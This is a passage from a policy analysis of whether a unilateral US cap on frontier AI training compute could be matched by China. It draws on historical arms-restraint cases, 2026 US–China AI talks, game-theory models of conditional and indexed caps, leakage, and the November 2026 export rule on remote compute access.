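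On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, and the pledge let it keep the missiles. Canada made the same pledge within a month, and more than 30 countries had joined by the end of 2023, though most of them had never had such weapons. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for the commitment, but Russia and China, the most important US rivals, voted against it.

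| Restraint | Visible to the rival? | Easy to reverse? | Military value given up | Main rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Partly | No | Low | Signed a treaty, expanded its programme in secret |
| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Mostly | Yes | Moderate | Kept testing |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Partly | Partly | Low | Announced similar cuts in eight days |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Low | Refused to join |

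Making restraint visible wasn't enough to get rivals to match it. The two most visible acts failed to persuade the main rival, while the 1991 success involved no inspections. Whether the rival already wanted to give up the same thing seems to explain more. Visibility matters more for whether restraint lasts, as the Soviet biological programme shows.

A compute cap's legal text would be visible, inspectors could check the largest data centres, and a later government could repeal the cap quickly if the chips were still in place. But a cap would give up far more than any of the four earlier steps, because frontier compute is one of the main sources of the American lead. The larger sacrifice would make the signal more convincing, though it would also increase what a rival gains by not following.

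### Why the record is hard to read

Governments usually restrain themselves when a weapon has lost its value or when they expect the other side to reciprocate, so the cases provide little evidence about what happens when a state gives up something important. A single event can also lead both sides to restrain themselves. The end of the Cold War would probably have led the Soviet Union to cut its short-range weapons even without Bush's announcement, though perhaps not within eight days.

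Successful examples are also easier to find than failures. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older control mechanisms, such as referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began when one party adopted a single rule without waiting for the others. This supports the idea that someone has to go first. But a list of surviving mechanisms leaves out the rules that one party adopted and nobody copied, so it can't show how often going first works. Failures can be just as misleading, because they may depend on who was in power. The American administration that refused to stop nuclear testing in 1985 was modernising its arsenal, and another administration might have answered differently.

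### China's public position

Chinese leaders talk about AI mainly in terms of cooperation and access. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These proposals include no limit on China's own training, and they suit a country that is behind, since shared models help followers catch up.

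There is little public evidence that Chinese leaders see themselves in a race to superintelligence. Chan's account of their priorities suggests they don't, and Rendall and colleagues reach a similar judgment. They describe the race as an idea that has taken hold in the United States, where a congressional commission called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build general AI. They want the US government to take safety measures alone and with China, partly to avoid provoking the race it fears.

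If they are right, China could match an American cap at little cost, much as the Soviet Union matched Bush's cuts. But a government that isn't racing today might start once the leader slowed down and first place came within reach. The Chinese military is also interested in speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says it has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

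### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, they agreed in Washington on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

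Before the third meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover ways of testing advanced models and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Such a channel could help with reciprocity by reducing misunderstandings, but it wouldn't reveal a secret training run because it depends on each side choosing to report its own problems.

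After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech outlet Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

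No result announced by early December limits training or compute. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States has added restrictions on the computing power that Chinese organisations can rent abroad, and Bessent has said that American labs must keep their advantage. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. China has therefore had no American cap to match, so its response to one is untested.

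## Can a cap be designed so that it costs the country less abroad?

A government can reduce the disadvantage a cap creates abroad by tying the cap to a rival state's actions, or by limiting the rival's compute at the same time. But tying the cap to the rival's actions requires good estimates of foreign compute, which don't exist, and limiting the rival's compute may make the rival less willing to restrain itself.

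### A cap that lapses if the rival doesn't join

A conditional cap stays in force only while the rival keeps to a similar limit. Suppose the home country adopts a cap of 1 in the all-pay auction where leadership is worth 10 to it and 6 to the rival.

| Home policy | Rival's gain if it matches | Rival's gain if it refuses | Home gain if the rival matches | Home gain if the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
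| Unconditional cap | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Cap that lapses on refusal | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The rival refuses to match an unconditional cap because it gains 5 by spending slightly more than 1. If the cap lapses whenever the rival fails to match it, the rival gains nothing on average by refusing, because it then faces an unrestrained home country. It therefore does better to match. With this conditional cap, the home country gains 4 whether or not the rival matches, the same as with no cap, but its chance of winning falls from 70 to 50 per cent if the rival matches.

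This works only if the home country notices a breach in time. Suppose the rival pretends to match the cap and escapes notice with probability q. Cheating then brings it 5q on average, compared with 2 for matching, so it cheats if q is above 40 per cent. The home firms must also be able to restart quickly, which is hard if the cap has kept them from buying chips.

As in Gan's inspection game, the threat to restart may not be credible if the government fears a catastrophe enough. A government may also lift the cap unnecessarily. Home firms gain when the cap lapses, so they have a reason to exaggerate foreign progress. Official estimates can also be very wrong, as when the US Air Force overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

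A safer version starts with a loose cap and tightens it once the rival accepts a limit. In the example, the home country could begin with a cap of 7 and offer to go down to 1 if the rival does. The rival faces the same choice as before, and the home country risks nothing while it waits because 7 is above the rival's reach. But nobody slows down until the rival accepts, and the rival learns little about the home country's intentions from an offer that the home country loses nothing by making.

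### A cap that rises with the rival's compute

An indexed cap rises automatically with the rival's largest known training run, so that the home country can keep a chosen margin. It doesn't require the rival's consent.

Suppose leadership is worth 200 to the home country and 100 to the follower in a lottery contest. Under a fixed cap of 10 units of compute, the follower uses 21.6 units and the home country wins 32 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that home firms may use 10 units or twice what the follower uses, whichever is more. Once the follower has used 5 units, each further unit it uses lets home firms use two more, so its chance of winning stays at one-third and the follower stops at 5. The home country uses 10 units and wins 67 per cent of the time, as it would without a cap, but the two sides together use 15 units instead of 67.

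The example assumes that the home country sees all the follower's compute and responds at once. If it sees only half, a cap set at double what it sees equals the follower's true effort. The follower then spends 10, and the home country's chance drops to 50 per cent.

Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the cap is three times the rival's largest known run. The table shows how old the home country's information can be before the rival's newest run exceeds the cap.

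| Share of the run's true size that the home country detects | If runs grow fivefold a year | If runs grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 months | 14 months |
| Half | 3 months | 5 months |
| A third | No delay allowed | No delay allowed |

Current estimates of Chinese compute are not nearly this good. ChinaTalk put rented foreign compute at more than a third of China's total in April 2026, but at roughly a fifth in November, after building a new model. The Institute for Progress puts it at nearly a quarter, with smuggled chips providing another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). The low end is more likely, according to the analysis, but a cap indexed to the high end would be 13 times as loose as one indexed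 to the low end.

A government could index the cap to the compute the rival has available instead of the compute it has used. This would guard against a rival that trains small models while it stockpiles chips for one large run. It would also loosen the cap, and these estimates already differ on capacity.

Even if the rival's compute is measured well, an indexed cap slows the home country only to the rival's pace. If Chinese training runs grow fivefold a year, so does the American limit. The cap then prevents the leader from pulling further ahead, but it can't hold AI development to a pace the government considers safe.

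US export policy already contains an index, though it ties the rival's supply to the home country's. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). If a home cap cut American purchases of these chips from a million to 600,000, China's limit would fall from 500,000 to 300,000.

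### Where the capped activity goes

Economists call it leakage when a rule pushes the activity it limits to places it doesn't cover. Michael Hoel studied a version of this in 1991, in which countries share the harm from pollution. When one country cuts its emissions, each further tonne does less harm, so another country has less reason to limit its own and may emit more. If one cuts 10 tonnes and the other adds 3, leakage is 30 per cent and total emissions still fall by 7. Hoel also found that a unilateral cut made before negotiations can raise total emissions, because it changes what each country stands to lose if the talks fail.

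Carbon can also leak when factories move abroad, or when fuel that the restrained country no longer buys becomes cheaper for everyone else. Both have parallels in AI. To see the second, suppose chipmakers can produce 100 units a year, of which home firms buy 80 and the rival buys 20. If a cap cuts home purchases to 50 and the rival buys the rest, total compute doesn't fall and the rival buys as much as home firms do.

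According to CFR, a US think tank, the January policy requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them. A cap would reduce American orders, so this condition would block fewer sales to China and the limit of one half would matter more.

The location and ownership of compute affect who leads, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted. If an American company trains its models in the Gulf to avoid a cap based on location, the United States largely keeps its lead, but the cap no longer slows development. Companies could feasibly do this. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes an agreement with the United Arab Emirates for a 5-gigawatt campus and up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Even at the typical chip speed given earlier, that many chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations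 in about 14 hours.

Chinese companies have already responded this way to American controls. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of it for five to seven years.

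A cap based on nationality would still apply to an American company that moved abroad, but it would give investors and engineers a reason to start or join a foreign company. If they did, the United States would lose part of its lead and the cap would lose part of its effect. No one knows how many people would leave. New companies would be the greater risk, because a large developer can't easily move its staff, customers and data centres.

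A government can combine the two tests, so that the cap covers everyone who trains on its soil and its own companies wherever they train. Anthropic made a similar change in September 2025, when it extended its ban on users in places such as China to companies anywhere whose controlling owners are based there, as Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate. A combined cap still wouldn't cover a foreign company training abroad.

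The United States might apply its cap to companies abroad through their chips, since American export law can restrict how buyers use them. It could license chips only to data centres that respected the cap. This would stop most leakage to countries that depend on American technology, but it would also impose the cap on allies. CNAS warns that relying heavily on restrictions can alienate allies and encourage them to look for other suppliers.

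### Exempting a national project

A government could cap private developers but exempt a project that it runs itself or that several companies share. In the all-pay example, suppose private labs face a cap of 3 while the national project may spend more than 6. The home country can still outspend the rival, so it keeps its 70 per cent chance of winning and uses as much compute as before.

The exemption therefore defeats the purpose of a cap meant to slow the most advanced development. A cap with the exemption may still serve a narrower aim, such as ending competition among domestic labs or concentrating dangerous work in one place that inspectors can watch.

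Pooling can slow the race somewhat even without a limit on the project. In the earlier lottery contest among three labs, merging the two home labs would cut total compute from 67 units to 50 and the country's chance of winning from 67 to 50 per cent. The cap of 10 units per lab reduced both to 45. In this model, under either policy, the country's chance of winning falls by one percentage point for each unit cut from total compute.

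Other states may see an exempt project as a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage such a bid, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that this threat already restrains the major powers. If this is right, an exemption could make the country less secure even though it preserves its odds of winning in the contest models. The exemption would also weaken any reassurance a strict cap might give rivals, who would see the government restraining everyone except itself.

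### Limiting the rival: the rule of November 2026

The home country can safely set a lower cap if it reduces the rival's reach. The main recent attempt to do this is a BIS rule released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on American technology.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. This limit equals about 760 H100s, which is low for frontier work, since that many chips would need about a year for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

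The rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid it through a subsidiary in Singapore. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres together and covers access through intermediaries. A data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts such rentals. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when someone else trains a model for a Chinese company, and a supplier counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence.

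The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers with American parent companies that meet its conditions (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). American developers could therefore still avoid a home cap based on location by training in those countries.

### How much could the rule slow China?

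ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute makes up a fifth of all Chinese compute, but a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models. For every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, it delays China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If this rate holds throughout the range, stopping half would delay it by more than five months. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, because Chinese labs can also copy American models.

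Some developers expect larger delays. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that the gap between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company lost all overseas compute. This is one company's worst case, and Moonshot relies on foreign data centres more than most.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares a strict policy, which also stops smuggling and ends the chip sales allowed in January, with a looser one that lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers. The last column below adds a hypothetical domestic cap that halves American compute.

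| US policy and Chinese chip production | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | Same, 2030 | 2030 with a home cap that halves US compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, slow growth | 7 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Looser controls, fast growth | 7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Firm controls, slow growth | 12 | 17 | 8.5 |
| Firm controls, fast growth | 12 | 5 | 2.5 |

Rhodium estimates that strict export controls would double the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027, from 6 to 12. The United States could then halve its compute and still have six times as much as China. If it kept all its compute instead, the controls would add about three months to the American lead, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate that each doubling adds a little over three months. By 2030, the result depends mostly on how many chips China can make.

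These gains depend on enforcement, which is doubtful. BIS will judge applications case by case and has not said what it will consider. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of a shopping or video app. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, probably TikTok's owner, ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, much of DayOne's compute could escape the rule.

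Chinese companies are also exploring access to American and European data centres through local entities with no obvious ties to China, according to the Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. ChinaTalk says the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, though it expects BIS to clarify this.

A court or a later administration could also undo the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its regulations didn't cover the service of providing compute, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power. American policy has already changed direction several times, including in January, when BIS relaxed its restrictions on chip sales. If a home cap is safe only while these controls last, it would need a clause that loosens it if they end.

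### Does weakening the rival make it less willing to join?

Some advocates of slowing AI development want both export controls on China and an agreement with it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to Rhodium, the reasoning is that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

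The opposing view, which Rhodium associates with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to replace American chips with its own. There is some evidence for this. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Hong Kong University economist Haishi Li says the controls leave Chinese chipmakers with "the whole Chinese market". AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* cites a Shanghai investor who said the rule had made everyone more determined to switch to domestic chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips.

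The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. But the share would also rise that much if domestic production stayed flat and China lost nearly all its foreign supply. China's main foundry still can't make the most advanced chips, and only a fifth of the output of a new Chinese memory chip is usable.

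Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. It has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which the United States allows China to buy, to encourage companies to use domestic chips. So the controls probably speed up a policy that China would have followed without them, though nobody has measured by how much.

In Rhodium's scenarios, firm controls leave the United States with a larger advantage in 2030 if China's chip production grows at the same rate under either policy. But if firm controls cause that production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the ratio in 2030 is 5 under both policies. The controls would then make a home cap safer for a few years but give the United States no lasting advantage.

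There is less evidence on whether China would cooperate. Its Commerce Ministry called the November rule an abuse of export controls, but the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and their talks on AI went ahead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times that China would find it awkward to retaliate because it claims not to depend on foreign compute. None of this shows how China would respond to a proposal for matching limits on training, which would be a bigger commitment than talks.

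The United States could instead offer to relax its controls if China accepted a limit. Rented compute suits this bargain better than exported chips because a cloud provider can end a rental, while chips already in China are hard to recover. If Chinese labs rented from American companies, the United States could also see part of their compute use, which would help it run a conditional or indexed cap. Controls that push those labs onto Chinese chips reduce their compute for now but make their remaining compute harder to measure.
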